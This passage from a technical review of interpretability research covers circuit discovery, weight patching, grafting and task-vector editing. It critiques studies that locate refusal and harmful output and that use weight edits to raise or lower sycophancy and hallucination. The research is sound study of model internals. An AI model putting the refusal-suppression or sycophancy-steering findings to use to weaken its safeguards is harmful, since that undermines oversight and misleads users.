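Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the method chooses $c_k$ so that the mask values add up to the budget. With scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2 and a budget of 2, $c_k$ is 0 and the mask is 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12. Training then raises the scores of components that help the model at that budget. Arora and colleagues show that the first training step is closely related to a gradient estimate like attribution patching, and that later steps can correct errors in that estimate. Training older masks at enough sizes to match this method's ranking took about 50 times as much compute.

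| Method | Search rule | Output | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Remove an edge if patching it changes little | One set of edges | A run for each edge | Depends on test order and misses back-ups |
| EAP | Change in activation times gradient | Ranking of edges | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair | Wrong for large changes |
| EAP-IG | The same with an averaged gradient | Ranking of edges | Several backward passes per prompt pair | Signs vary between examples |
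| Learned masks | Train the mask on the task | One set or a ranking | Often thousands of training steps | May optimise the score rather than explain the model |

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, compares these methods on four models with between 117 million and 8 billion weights. The tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. For each circuit, the benchmark keeps the selected edges and patches everything outside them, then computes

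$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

where $m$ is the difference between the logits for two answers. If the full model scores 3.0 and the empty circuit −1.0, a circuit that scores 2.0 has a faithfulness of 0.75. A circuit that scores 7.0 has a faithfulness of 2, because it leaves out components that work against the right answer.

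MIB repeats this for circuits of different sizes and summarises the results with two metrics. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness across sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, and 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports these results for indirect object identification on a private test set. The ensemble averages the scores of four methods.

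| Method | GPT-2, CPR | GPT-2, CMD | Qwen-2.5, CPR | Qwen-2.5, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Ensemble | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 |

The two columns for a model can't be scores for the same circuits, because an average faithfulness of 1.85 would give a CMD of at least 0.85, and the CMD is only 0.03. The circuits probably differ because a CPR circuit contains only edges that help the right answer, while a CMD circuit also includes strong edges that oppose it. CMD is more useful to researchers locating a behaviour, because a description of the model should include the parts that work against the behaviour.

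No method is best in every setting. On one multiple-choice task in Llama-3.1, Nikankin and colleagues' method did worse than plain EAP, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09.

By September 2026, Arora and colleagues' learned masks led the public leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 on the private test set against the runner-up's 1.95. This is a large improvement in CPR, but CPR is a questionable target. The circuits favour the right answer over five times as strongly as the full model does, and the masks were trained to maximise the same logit difference that CPR uses. Arora and colleagues point out two other flaws: large circuits dominate the average, and even a random ranking scores about 0.25. They therefore introduced a second measure, which gives more weight to small circuits and is based on how often the model still prefers the right answer. On this measure, their standard method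 sometimes beat integrated gradients and sometimes came slightly behind.

Most of these circuits are also coarse. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that MIB works with whole attention heads and MLP layers. A single MLP layer in Llama-3.1-8B has about 176 million weights, so a circuit that includes one barely narrows down the responsible weights.

### Attribution graphs

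A circuit made of heads and layers shows where information goes but not what that information means. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) observes that methods such as EAP increasingly automate the search for circuits, but explaining them is still largely done by people.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced Anthropic's attribution graphs, which make a model's computation easier to explain. The researchers train a replacement for the model's MLP layers. Its units, called features, are rarely active and often respond to one recognisable idea. The researchers then trace how the features influence each other on a single prompt. When a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, the graph can show features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which promote "Austin". Researchers can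 test the graph by changing the Texas features and checking whether the answer changes to another state's capital.

In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers also found a general feature for harmful requests. It seemed to combine features for particular kinds of harm, and the researchers think it formed during fine-tuning from features learned in pretraining.

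Attribution graphs are less informative about weights. Each graph covers one prompt, and its features belong to the replacement model rather than the original. The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't explain why a head attended to one word rather than another. They are most useful for suggesting the steps of a computation, which researchers then have to test in the original model.

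### Causal tracing and the editing dispute

Researchers have often treated a location found by patching as the place where the model stores something. The best-known case is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They gave a model a prompt about the location of the Space Needle and added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored one activation at a time to see which brought the answer back. The most effective activations were in the middle layers at the subject's last token, and the MLP layers there contributed most. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLP layers store facts, and showed that they could replace one fact with another by changing the weights of a single MLP layer.

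Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that editing did not work best in the layers where tracing found the largest effects, contrary to what the conclusion implies. The success of an edit depended heavily on the layer, but the tracing result for a given fact was almost no help in choosing one. They also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing helped predict success for only one kind, and even there the layer number was a far better predictor.

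One reply is that editing and tracing measure different things. Suppose an MLP in layer 15 adds 4 to the logit for "Seattle". An edit in layer 5 that adds 6 to the logit for "Paris" will change the answer, and an edit in layer 20 might too, but neither changes the weights that produce "Seattle". An edit to another layer can also erase the fact by subtracting 4 from the logit for "Seattle". A successful edit therefore shows that changing a layer can change the answer, but not that the original answer came from that layer.

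This reply also weakens the original argument, which used the successful edits as evidence for the location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch found a case in which well-optimised changes at random locations worked as well as retraining the whole model, so a successful edit at a chosen location is very weak evidence that the behaviour is located there.

Later work suggests that location does matter for how well an edit lasts. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo and colleagues compared editing components chosen for their effect on the output with editing components involved in looking up the fact. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the researchers rephrased the questions, and they made the removed facts harder for the models to relearn. This fits the distinction between carrying a signal and creating it, since an edit to a component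 that only carries a fact can leave the fact available by another route.

The same distinction applies to causal tracing. Restoring the activation at the subject's last token may recover the answer "Seattle" because the MLP there retrieved the fact, or because the activation carries information from earlier layers. Patching weights between two versions of a model tests the role of the weights more directly.

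### Circuits for refusal

*Refusal mechanisms*, an early attempt to find a refusal circuit, describes initial experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat with prompts that differed only in the object the user wanted to make, such as a pie or a bomb. The experiments measured the logit for "Sorry" minus the logit for "Sure". Patching activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones pointed to six attention heads in layers 5 to 10. With these heads patched, the model offered to help with the pie but warned that it couldn't provide recipes involving underage labour. Doubling the heads' contributions made it refuse outright.

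The heads can therefore produce a refusal, though only partly at their normal strength, but they aren't necessary for refusal. In a comment on the post, the researchers report that the model still refused harmful requests when they removed the six heads or replaced their outputs with those from harmless prompts, and they infer that the model has other routes to refusal. Testing only whether the heads could produce refusals would have made them look like the refusal mechanism.

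*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi and colleagues, 2024) later found that refusal in each of 13 chat models depends on one direction in the residual stream. Many weights could contribute to that direction.

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, identified MLP neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, in both base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Suppressing these neurons made the tuned models refuse much less often, but in base models it mostly changed the content of the answers. Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns an existing structure in the late layers into a gate for refusals.

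The evidence for the late layers is weak, because the same pattern appears for unrelated tasks. This table shows the share of the 200 selected neurons that were in the last three layers of Llama-3.2-1B:

| Task | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 82.0% | 87.0% |
| Capital cities | 89.0% | 86.5% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 80.5% | 82.5% |

The search ranks neurons by the raw difference in their activations, so it may simply favour layers where activations are large.

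Only 8.5% of the neurons selected for refusal in the tuned Llama model were also selected in its base version. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figure was 14%. Herring and colleagues take this to mean that fine-tuning replaced most of the individual neurons. But the overlap was also low for capital cities (14.5% and 29%), and fine-tuning is unlikely to rebuild a model's knowledge of capitals. The search used very few prompts, so much of the difference between the tuned and base selections could be noise. Running the search twice on the same model with different prompts would show how much the selection varies by chance.

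Another problem with the comparison to base models is that most of them rarely refused anything, so suppressing the neurons could not reduce refusals by much. Suppressing them in Qwen2.5-72B, the base model that refused most, reduced refusals from 35% to 21%, which doesn't fit the claim that these neurons affect refusals only after fine-tuning.

The measure also looks unreliable. The unaltered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has a refusal rate of 43% on 100 harmful prompts in one table and 90% in another. Herring and colleagues attribute the gap to the different examples they used to find the neurons, but that choice can't affect a model they haven't changed.

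Arora and colleagues applied their learned masks to the differences in weights between base and instruction-tuned Llama models. They trained the masks on a judge's scores for whole answers. A small share of the rows accounted for most of the refusals, and altering those rows harmed other abilities less than altering rows chosen by a gradient method with the same objective. This is stronger evidence about weights than activation patching can provide, but it covers only weights that changed between the two checkpoints.

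### Causal mediation of harmful output

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, used patching to study harmful output in six models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones and replaced activations from the harmful run with those from the harmless run. The effect of a component is how much closer this brings the model's next-token probabilities to those for the harmless prompt:

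$$\text{effect} = \|P_{\text{harmful}} - P_{\text{harmless}}\| - \|P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{harmless}}\|$$

Late MLP layers had the largest positive effects, and most attention layers had effects close to zero. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful output comes mainly from failures in late MLP layers.

The measure doesn't support such a specific conclusion. It covers only the next token, and any difference between the prompts can affect it, including their topics. For one pair of prompts the researchers examined, about making a bomb and making a book, patching a late layer changed the most likely token from "calor" to "shelter", and neither looks like the start of a refusal or of a harmful answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the largest effect of an MLP layer was also about the same before and after instruction tuning (0.15), although refusals come mostly from that tuning.

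When Ganguli and Moraffah patched whole layers, they found effects near zero in the middle layers and negative effects in the last layer. These results are harder still to explain. Replacing the entire residual stream after a layer, at every position, gives all later layers exactly what they received in the harmless run. The output should then match the harmless output, so patching any layer should have the maximum effect. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that the paired prompts had different lengths, so some activations ended up at the wrong positions.

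When Ganguli and Moraffah patched small groups of neurons, most models showed no statistically significant peak in the late layers. They take this as confirmation that a sparse set of neurons controls harmful output, but it fits at least as well with an effect spread over many neurons that each contribute very little.

### Choosing between patching and pruning scores

Patching suits behaviours that show up in one token and can be tested with closely matched prompts. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), which studies how an irrelevant number can influence a model's estimate, checks that its measure tracks the behaviour before searching for a circuit. This check is harder for a harmful answer several paragraphs long, because the first token may show whether the model will refuse but not whether it can write the rest of the answer.

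| | Patching and circuit searches | SNIP and Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers must specify | Matched prompts, a measure and the components to test | Target data, usually comparison data, and cut-offs |
| Unit returned | Usually heads, layers or the edges between them | Single weights |
| Cost | A run for each component, or a few passes per prompt pair for gradient estimates | Forward passes for Wanda, and a forward and a backward pass per example for SNIP |
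| Long answers | Difficult, because the measure usually covers one token | Straightforward, because the scores cover every token of an answer |

The two approaches can be combined. In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (2025), Hatefi and colleagues score single weights with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that divides credit for an output among earlier parts of the model. In its basic form, a weight's share of the credit $R_i$ for output $y_i$ is

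$$R_{ij} = \frac{W_{ij}\,x_j}{y_i}\,R_i$$

If two weights contribute 3 and −1 to a row's output of 2, and that output has a credit of 4, the weights receive credits of 6 and −2. When $R_i$ equals $y_i\,\delta_i$, the formula reduces to $W_{ij}\,x_j\,\delta_i$, which is the SNIP score with its sign kept. The methods differ mainly in how they pass credit back through attention and other nonlinear steps.

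Hatefi and colleagues used these scores on Llama and OPT models to delete weights with little relevance to general text, extract the weights needed for indirect object identification, and remove weights that mattered for toxic output but not for ordinary text. The extraction produced a circuit made of individual weights, which neither ACDC nor EAP normally provides. This circuit still needs the same tests as any other selection of weights, especially since LRP did poorly when Eswar and colleagues used it to rank whole rows.

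## Comparing and exchanging weights between two versions of a model

Suppose one checkpoint of a model answers in capital letters when told to, and an earlier checkpoint does not. Given the same prompt, the two behave differently only because their weights differ. A researcher can therefore copy some weights from the later checkpoint into the earlier one and test whether the earlier one then follows the instruction.

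This narrows the search, but the weight difference contains everything the training changed. Besides the use of capital letters, that may include the model's tone, the length of its answers and how readily it refuses.

### Grafting

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model with roughly 100 million weights, on 13 tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. They then built hybrids of the original and fine-tuned models, which they call grafted models:

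$$\theta_i = \theta_i^{\text{original}} + \gamma_i\,(\theta_i^{\text{tuned}} - \theta_i^{\text{original}})$$

The mask value $\gamma_i$ is 1 if weight $i$ takes its fine-tuned value and 0 if it keeps its original value. Gradient descent adjusted the mask, starting from the weights that had changed most, until the hybrid model did well on the task.

Copying fewer than 8,500 fine-tuned weights, or 0.01% of the total, into the original model was enough to keep at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on every task. That percentage somewhat overstates how much of the improvement was recovered, because it includes accuracy the original model already had. On QNLI, a test with two possible answers, the hybrid model scored 84.7% and the fine-tuned model 88.0%. If the original model only guessed, scoring 50%, the hybrid recovered 34.7 of the 38 points gained by fine-tuning, or 91%.

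Choosing the weights that had changed most worked much worse at this size. Setting the remaining weights to zero, rather than to their original values, failed even when the hybrid kept 90% of the fine-tuned weights. So the few thousand weights contain what fine-tuning added to a model that could already process English, and they can't do the task alone.

Choosing the mask is also a mild form of training, since gradient descent selects the weight changes that raise accuracy. A good control would be to optimise an equally small mask over the weight changes from fine-tuning on an unrelated task.

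Some evidence suggests that each set of weights is specific to its task. In a model fine-tuned on eight tasks at once, the sets for different tasks overlapped very little, though slightly more when the tasks were similar. Copying one task's set mostly helped that task and a few related ones.

However, the compactness depended on how the model was trained. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, they found no small set of weights that worked unless they added a penalty for changing weights. A skill may therefore be compact in one checkpoint and spread out in another that performs equally well.

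Panigrahi and colleagues also trained a model on three tasks in turn, protecting each task's set of weights from later changes. Accuracy on the first task fell from 88.0% to 86.5%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning left it at 67.5%. Freezing worked much less well for Wei and colleagues' refusal weights, but Panigrahi and colleagues also reset all weights outside the relevant sets to their original values for each test.

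### Weight Patching

Grafting searches for a set of weights that work together. Weight Patching, by Sun and colleagues, copies one component at a time from a tuned model into its base model. For an MLP neuron, it copies all the incoming and outgoing weights. For an attention head, it copies only the query and output weights, because many recent models share key and value weights between heads.

One component rarely changes a whole answer, so Sun and colleagues measure an internal signal instead. They give the tuned model prompts with and without an instruction, and average the difference in the residual stream at a chosen position. This gives a direction associated with following the instruction. They choose the layer where adding the direction to the base model best restores the behaviour. The signal $F$ is the similarity between the stream at that layer and the direction, and a component's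 score is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{F(\text{patched}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}$$

averaged over prompts. If the signal is 0.2 in the base model, 0.8 in the tuned model and 0.5 after patching, the recovery is 0.3/0.6, or one half.

Patching every neuron separately takes a long time, so Sun and colleagues also estimate the effect from the gradient in the base model:

$$F(\text{patched}) - F(\text{base}) \approx \sum_{p}\Delta\theta_p\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_p}$$

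The sum runs over the component's weights, and $\Delta\theta_p$ is how much tuning changed weight $p$. As in SNIP, this is only a first-order estimate. If a component has two changed weights, with changes of 0.1 and −0.2 and gradients of 1.5 and −0.5, the estimated rise is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. Dividing by 0.6 gives an estimated recovery of 0.42, compared with the true value of 0.5 in this example.

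Sun and colleagues compared the estimate with exact patching, averaging over six tasks:

| Model | Top 20 heads in common | Top 1,000 neurons in common | Time for exact neuron search | Time for estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

The estimate makes the search practical, but in the largest model it misses half of the top neurons. Patching the neurons it ranks highest can remove false positives but can't recover those it ranked too low.

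### Where instruction following seems to come from

The six tasks come from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capitals or using no commas. Sun and colleagues left out the other IFEval tasks because the directions they found for those tasks were too weak.

For the capitals task in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while Weight Patching identified MLP neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. The early neurons had large effects in both tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons create the signal, middle heads collect and route it, and later neurons turn it into text.

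In all three Llama models, Weight Patching had independently selected, on average, about 35% of the neurons that tracing identified as supplying the top 20 heads. This overlap supports the proposed sequence. The same general pattern appeared across tasks, but the neurons differed, and restoring one task's neurons usually helped that task most.

However, patching one component into the base model may favour early components. Suppose tuning raises an early neuron's signal from 0 to 1, and also raises the share of it that a later head passes on from 0.5 to 1. The output is the product of the two numbers:

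| Model | Neuron's signal | Share passed on by the head | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Base with tuned neuron | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Base with tuned head | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuned | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuned with base head | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Weight Patching gives the neuron a recovery of 0.5 and the head a recovery of zero, although the change to the head accounts for half of the final output. The head's contribution appears only in the reverse exchange in the last row. Sun and colleagues found that the important heads pay more attention to the instruction in the tuned model than in the base model, which could result from changes in their weights or in their inputs. Restoring only those heads' base weights in the tuned model would help determine which.

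Attention plays a larger role in other exchanges. *Beyond Learning* (2026) transplants modules between Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version, and attributes to attention many of the differences between them, including answer length and when the model stops writing. These changes are broader than obeying one instruction, so this result and the earlier one may both be right.

Replacing a single head's weights can also have a large effect. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a task on which models temporarily do worse than chance during training. The researchers copied one head's weights from a later checkpoint into the checkpoint at the low point. This closed 35%, 68% and 41% of the performance gap between the two checkpoints in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, respectively. The head computed its activations from the earlier model's inputs, so the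 improvement came from the copied weights.

### The model-merging check

If Weight Patching finds the weights that matter for an ability, its scores should help combine several specialised models into one. Sun and colleagues tested this with versions of Llama-2-13B tuned for instructions, maths and code. Merging normally adds the weight changes from each model in the same proportions throughout. They set the proportions separately for each component, giving a larger share to the model in which that component had a higher score.

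Their merged models had the best average over six benchmarks in three of four combinations. Without IFEval, the method that came closest (or, for code and maths, won) does slightly better every time:

| Models merged | Weight Patching, six benchmarks | Best other method, six benchmarks | Weight Patching, without IFEval | Same other method, without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, instructions | 37.8 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 34.8 |
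| Code, maths | 33.2 | 33.7 | 34.9 | 35.7 |
| Instructions, maths | 37.7 | 36.7 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| All three | 37.8 | 37.0 | 36.9 | 38.1 |

The advantage therefore comes entirely from the benchmark that Sun and colleagues also used to study instruction following. This is consistent with the method having found weights for following such instructions, but it is no evidence that the method located weights for maths or coding better than existing merging methods do. The merged code and instruction model also scored 54% on IFEval, compared with 35.5% for the instruction model alone, so the gain can't come only from preserving that model's ability.

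### Exchanging weights at chosen positions and layers

A weight can have different effects at different points in a text. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, therefore switched between original and fine-tuned weights while a model processed a prompt. They had fine-tuned four models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in films.

Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer worked nearly as well as the fully fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere else gave almost no correct answers. In some cases, one of the two places was enough, so some models could recall the same fact in two ways.

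Nief and colleagues also tried to separate the facts from everything else that fine-tuning teaches. Models that learn "A starred with B" generally don't learn "B starred with A", so the researchers trained a second model on the same kind of sentences, but only in the opposite order to the one they tested. This model learned the format but not the facts in the tested order. Exchanging weights between the two fine-tuned models isolated the facts much better than a comparison with the original model. At the last token, in Gemma and Llama, most of the effect of the exchange came from attention output matrices and MLPs in the last quarter of the layers.

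The hybrid models sometimes gave most of their probability to common words such as "the". Nief and colleagues suspect that mixing the two sets of weights makes the model's predictions uncertain, so a failed exchange doesn't prove that the copied weights are irrelevant.

At a coarser scale, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, copied consecutive layers from reasoning-trained models into instruction-tuned ones. They chose spans where reasoning training had most changed how a layer's activations relate to those elsewhere in the model. These spans covered 15% to 35% of the layers in six sets of models.

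Copying the selected span of weights raised accuracy by an average of 3 to 5 percentage points on three sets of maths problems, whereas copying equally wide spans that didn't overlap it lowered accuracy. Part of this comparison reused the problems used to select the span, but on 413 other problems, accuracy also rose in five of six models, by 0.7 to 3.6 points.

The span was almost uncorrelated with the size of the weight changes (median correlation −0.014), and grafts centred on the largest changes did worse in all 18 comparisons. As in the earlier grafting experiments, how much a weight changed was a poor guide to whether it mattered.

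The location also depended on the data used to select it. When Lee, Yu and colleagues selected spans using harder competition problems from 2025, none of the new spans overlapped the original span for the same model, and they were less effective even on those harder problems.

### Restoring damaged weights

Weight exchange can also repair a model. In *NLSR*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) worked on models that had lost some of their safety because their fine-tuning data included harmful examples. They restored weights in the small matrices that a common fine-tuning method adds to a model.

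They began by making a reference model that was safer than the original. If $W_0$ is a weight after supervised fine-tuning and $W_a$ its value after preference training, the reference value is

$$W_e = W_a + \beta\,(W_a - W_0)$$

with $\beta = 0.9$. A weight that moved from 0.3 to 0.5 during preference training would therefore become 0.68. They next used a projection similar to ActSVD to find the 20% of weights most important in safe answers. Finally, they compared these weights with their counterparts in the fine-tuned model, layer by layer, and mostly replaced them in the layers where the two differed most.

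In Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of reviews, the choice of weights made a clear difference:

| Weights restored | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 56.6% |
| Random | 46.1% |
| Selected with Wanda | 31.4% |
| Selected with SNIP | 30.1% |
| Selected with NLSR's own method | 20.4% |

Accuracy on the reviews did not fall, but replacing randomly chosen weights achieved 29% of the full reduction. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the random selection including some safety weights. Replacing any of the weights could also undo part of the harmful fine-tuning, regardless of which weights are responsible for safety.

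The exaggerated reference model also accounts for much of the improvement. In a test with a news-classification model, 44.4% of answers were harmful with an ordinary reference and 29.9% with the exaggerated one, so the method adds safety as well as restoring it. Li and colleagues also found that NLSR's selections can change greatly with the data, so the repair may be useful even if the repaired weights are not where safety is stored.

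### Weight arithmetic

Researchers can also keep the entire difference between two checkpoints. This difference, the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones, is called a task vector. Adding a multiple of it to a model tends to strengthen the trained behaviour, and subtracting it tends to weaken the behaviour.

A plain task vector includes everything the fine-tuning taught. Fierro and Roger (2026) instead subtract two fine-tuned models, one trained to show a behaviour and the other to show its opposite:

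$$v = (\theta_+ - \theta_0) - (\theta_- - \theta_0) = \theta_+ - \theta_-$$

Suppose a weight starts at 1.0 and rises to 1.5 if the model learns to flatter users, or to 1.2 if it learns to be frank. The task vectors for flattery and frankness then have values of 0.5 and 0.2 at this weight. If learning the shared format of the answers added 0.35 in both cases, while flattery added 0.15 and frankness subtracted 0.15, then subtracting the frankness value from the flattery value cancels the effect of the format and leaves 0.3. The effect of any other consistent difference between the two sets of answers, such as length, would also remain.

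In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) tested task vectors and a contrastive method of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. A judge model scored each trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), from 0 to 100. The researchers used school maths problems to check for side effects.

| Model and trait | Trait, unedited | Trait, task vector | Trait, contrastive | Maths, unedited | Maths, task vector | Maths, contrastive |
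|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sycophancy | 3.6 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 77.1% | 76.0% | 77.4% |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 4.4 | 60.1 | 91.0 | 78.5% | 78.2% | 63.8% |
| Llama, hallucination | 17.0 | 94.5 | 99.1 | 77.1% | 76.4% | 36.1% |
| Qwen, hallucination | 11.5 | 74.0 | 100.0 | 78.5% | 79.5% | 63.8% |

Both methods changed the traits strongly, but the contrastive one damaged the model's maths ability in three of the four cases. For each method, Perin and colleagues reported the edit that scored highest on the trait while keeping the model's answers coherent, so weaker edits might have done less harm.

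Subtraction also reduced sycophancy. In a test where the unedited Llama scored 92, presumably because the prompts encouraged sycophancy, task vectors lowered the score to 32 and the contrastive method lowered it to 25, with almost no effect on maths performance. But when the contrastive method reduced hallucination in Llama, the model solved only 0.3% of the maths problems. Its accuracy on MMLU fell by only four points, so it may have stopped giving usable answers rather than lost its general knowledge.

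### Why steering is not locating

All these methods except Perin and colleagues' need a second checkpoint with the same architecture, and the two models must nearly always share the same starting weights. If they were trained separately, the fifth neuron of a layer may have an entirely different function in each, so exchanging it would reveal little. Behaviours learned early in pretraining are especially hard to study, because developers seldom release checkpoints from before the model learned them.

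Weight arithmetic is also limited as a way to locate behaviours, because a task vector can cover billions of weights and, as in the dispute over editing facts, a successful change doesn't show where the behaviour normally comes from. For example, Perin and colleagues took a direction in the activations associated with a trait and added a low-rank component to each attention output matrix, so that the matrix would push the residual stream along that direction. Without any fine-tuning, this raised Llama's sycophancy score to 94.6, more than the task vector did, even though the researchers had chosen which matrices to change.

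An edit's effect also depends on the model's other weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) studied models with a steering direction built into their weights. Further fine-tuning often weakened the steered behaviour substantially, yet it reversed no more than 2% of the edit in any run. A researcher who inspected only the edited weights would have found them nearly intact and could have wrongly concluded that the behaviour was intact too.

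## When small weights matter

Magnitude pruning deletes a model's smallest weights first, on the assumption that they matter least. This assumption fails when a small weight multiplies a very large activation. It also fails in other cases, which are relevant to anyone searching for the weights behind a behaviour such as refusal, which models mostly learn after pretraining has set the sizes of the weights.

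### Four meanings of "small"

Researchers who study this question call several different things small:

- A small weight has a value close to zero.
- A small change is a slight difference between a weight's values before and after some training. The weight itself may be large.
- A small singular value belongs to a weak pattern in a matrix. In SVD, each singular value measures the strength of one of the simple patterns that add up to the matrix.
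- Low curvature means that the loss bends little when a weight, or a combination of weights, moves.

A matrix can have a weak pattern without having any small weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix} = 0.95\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} + 0.05\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The two patterns have singular values of 1.9 and 0.1. Removing the weak one changes each weight by only 0.05 and doesn't affect the output when the two inputs are equal. But the strong pattern responds only to the sum of the inputs, so without the weak one, any two pairs of inputs with the same sum produce the same output. Small weights can also combine into a strong pattern. For example, a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns in which every weight is 0.01 has a singular value of 10.

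A small weight can also have a higher saliency than a large one if its curvature is high enough. By the Optimal Brain Damage formula, a weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.01 has a saliency of 0.02, while a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 10 has a saliency of 0.05.

In some matrices, the size of a single weight is partly arbitrary. Suppose an attention head multiplies an input by value weights of 5 and 0, then combines the two results with output weights of 2 and 1. The output is 5 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 10 times the input. Rotating both pairs of weights by the same angle can give value weights of 3 and 4 and output weights of 0.4 and 2.2. The output is then 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 2.2, which is still 10 times the input. The two heads compute the same thing, but magnitude pruning would treat their weights differently. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used rotations of this kind to rearrange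 a model's weights without changing its outputs.

### Many small weights acting together

Suppose a row has one weight of 5 and 10,000 weights of magnitude 0.01, and every input is 1. If the small weights are all positive, they add 100 to the output, 20 times as much as the large weight does. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and their total typically has a magnitude of about $0.01\times\sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$.

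An importance score for single weights can't distinguish these cases. Suppose the loss is half the square of the change in the row's output:

| Weights deleted | Sum of the losses from deleting each weight alone | Loss from deleting them together |
|---|---|---|
| The weight of 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 10,000 weights of 0.01, all positive | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 weights of 0.01, random signs | 0.5 | About 0.5 on average |

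The sum is right when the contributions are unrelated, and 10,000 times too low when they all push the same way.

This may help explain why OPT-175B collapsed when Frantar and Alistarh deleted more than 30% of its weights, starting with the smallest, although large activations probably explain some of the damage. But when Orgad and colleagues deleted random weights that matched their selected ones in size, little changed, so not every group of small weights matters.

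### Difficult tasks

In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) argued that small weights hold knowledge that models need mainly for difficult tasks. The name refers to parts of the genome that biologists once dismissed as useless.

In their first experiment, they compared two ways of preparing RoBERTa for a task. Dense transfer fine-tunes the whole pretrained model. Sparse transfer first sets the smallest weights to zero and keeps them there during fine-tuning. They made a task harder by providing less training data.

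They also pruned the chat model Vicuna-7B without any fine-tuning. They made its tasks easier or harder by changing the number of answer options, the number of worked examples in the prompt, or the length of the passage that contained the answer. The model could generally still handle the easy versions after losing 10% to 15% of its weights. On MMLU, it could lose up to 14% with no drop in accuracy if the prompt included five worked examples, but not if the prompt included none. Performance fell more on the harder versions throughout, including when the researchers used Wanda or SparseGPT to choose which weights to remove.

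Some of this pattern may come from the way they measured damage, as a fraction of the intact model's score. Suppose a model knows half the answers and guesses the rest, and pruning halves its knowledge:

| Answer options | Intact score | Pruned score | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 62.5% | 17% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 43.75% | 30% |

The loss of knowledge is identical, but the version with four options looks more fragile because guessing helps less. The passage-length test avoids this problem because the model has to write the answer itself.

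The experiments also lacked a comparison with random deletions, so they show that difficult tasks tolerate less pruning but not that small weights in particular store what those tasks need.

A further experiment is more persuasive. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa models in four ways:

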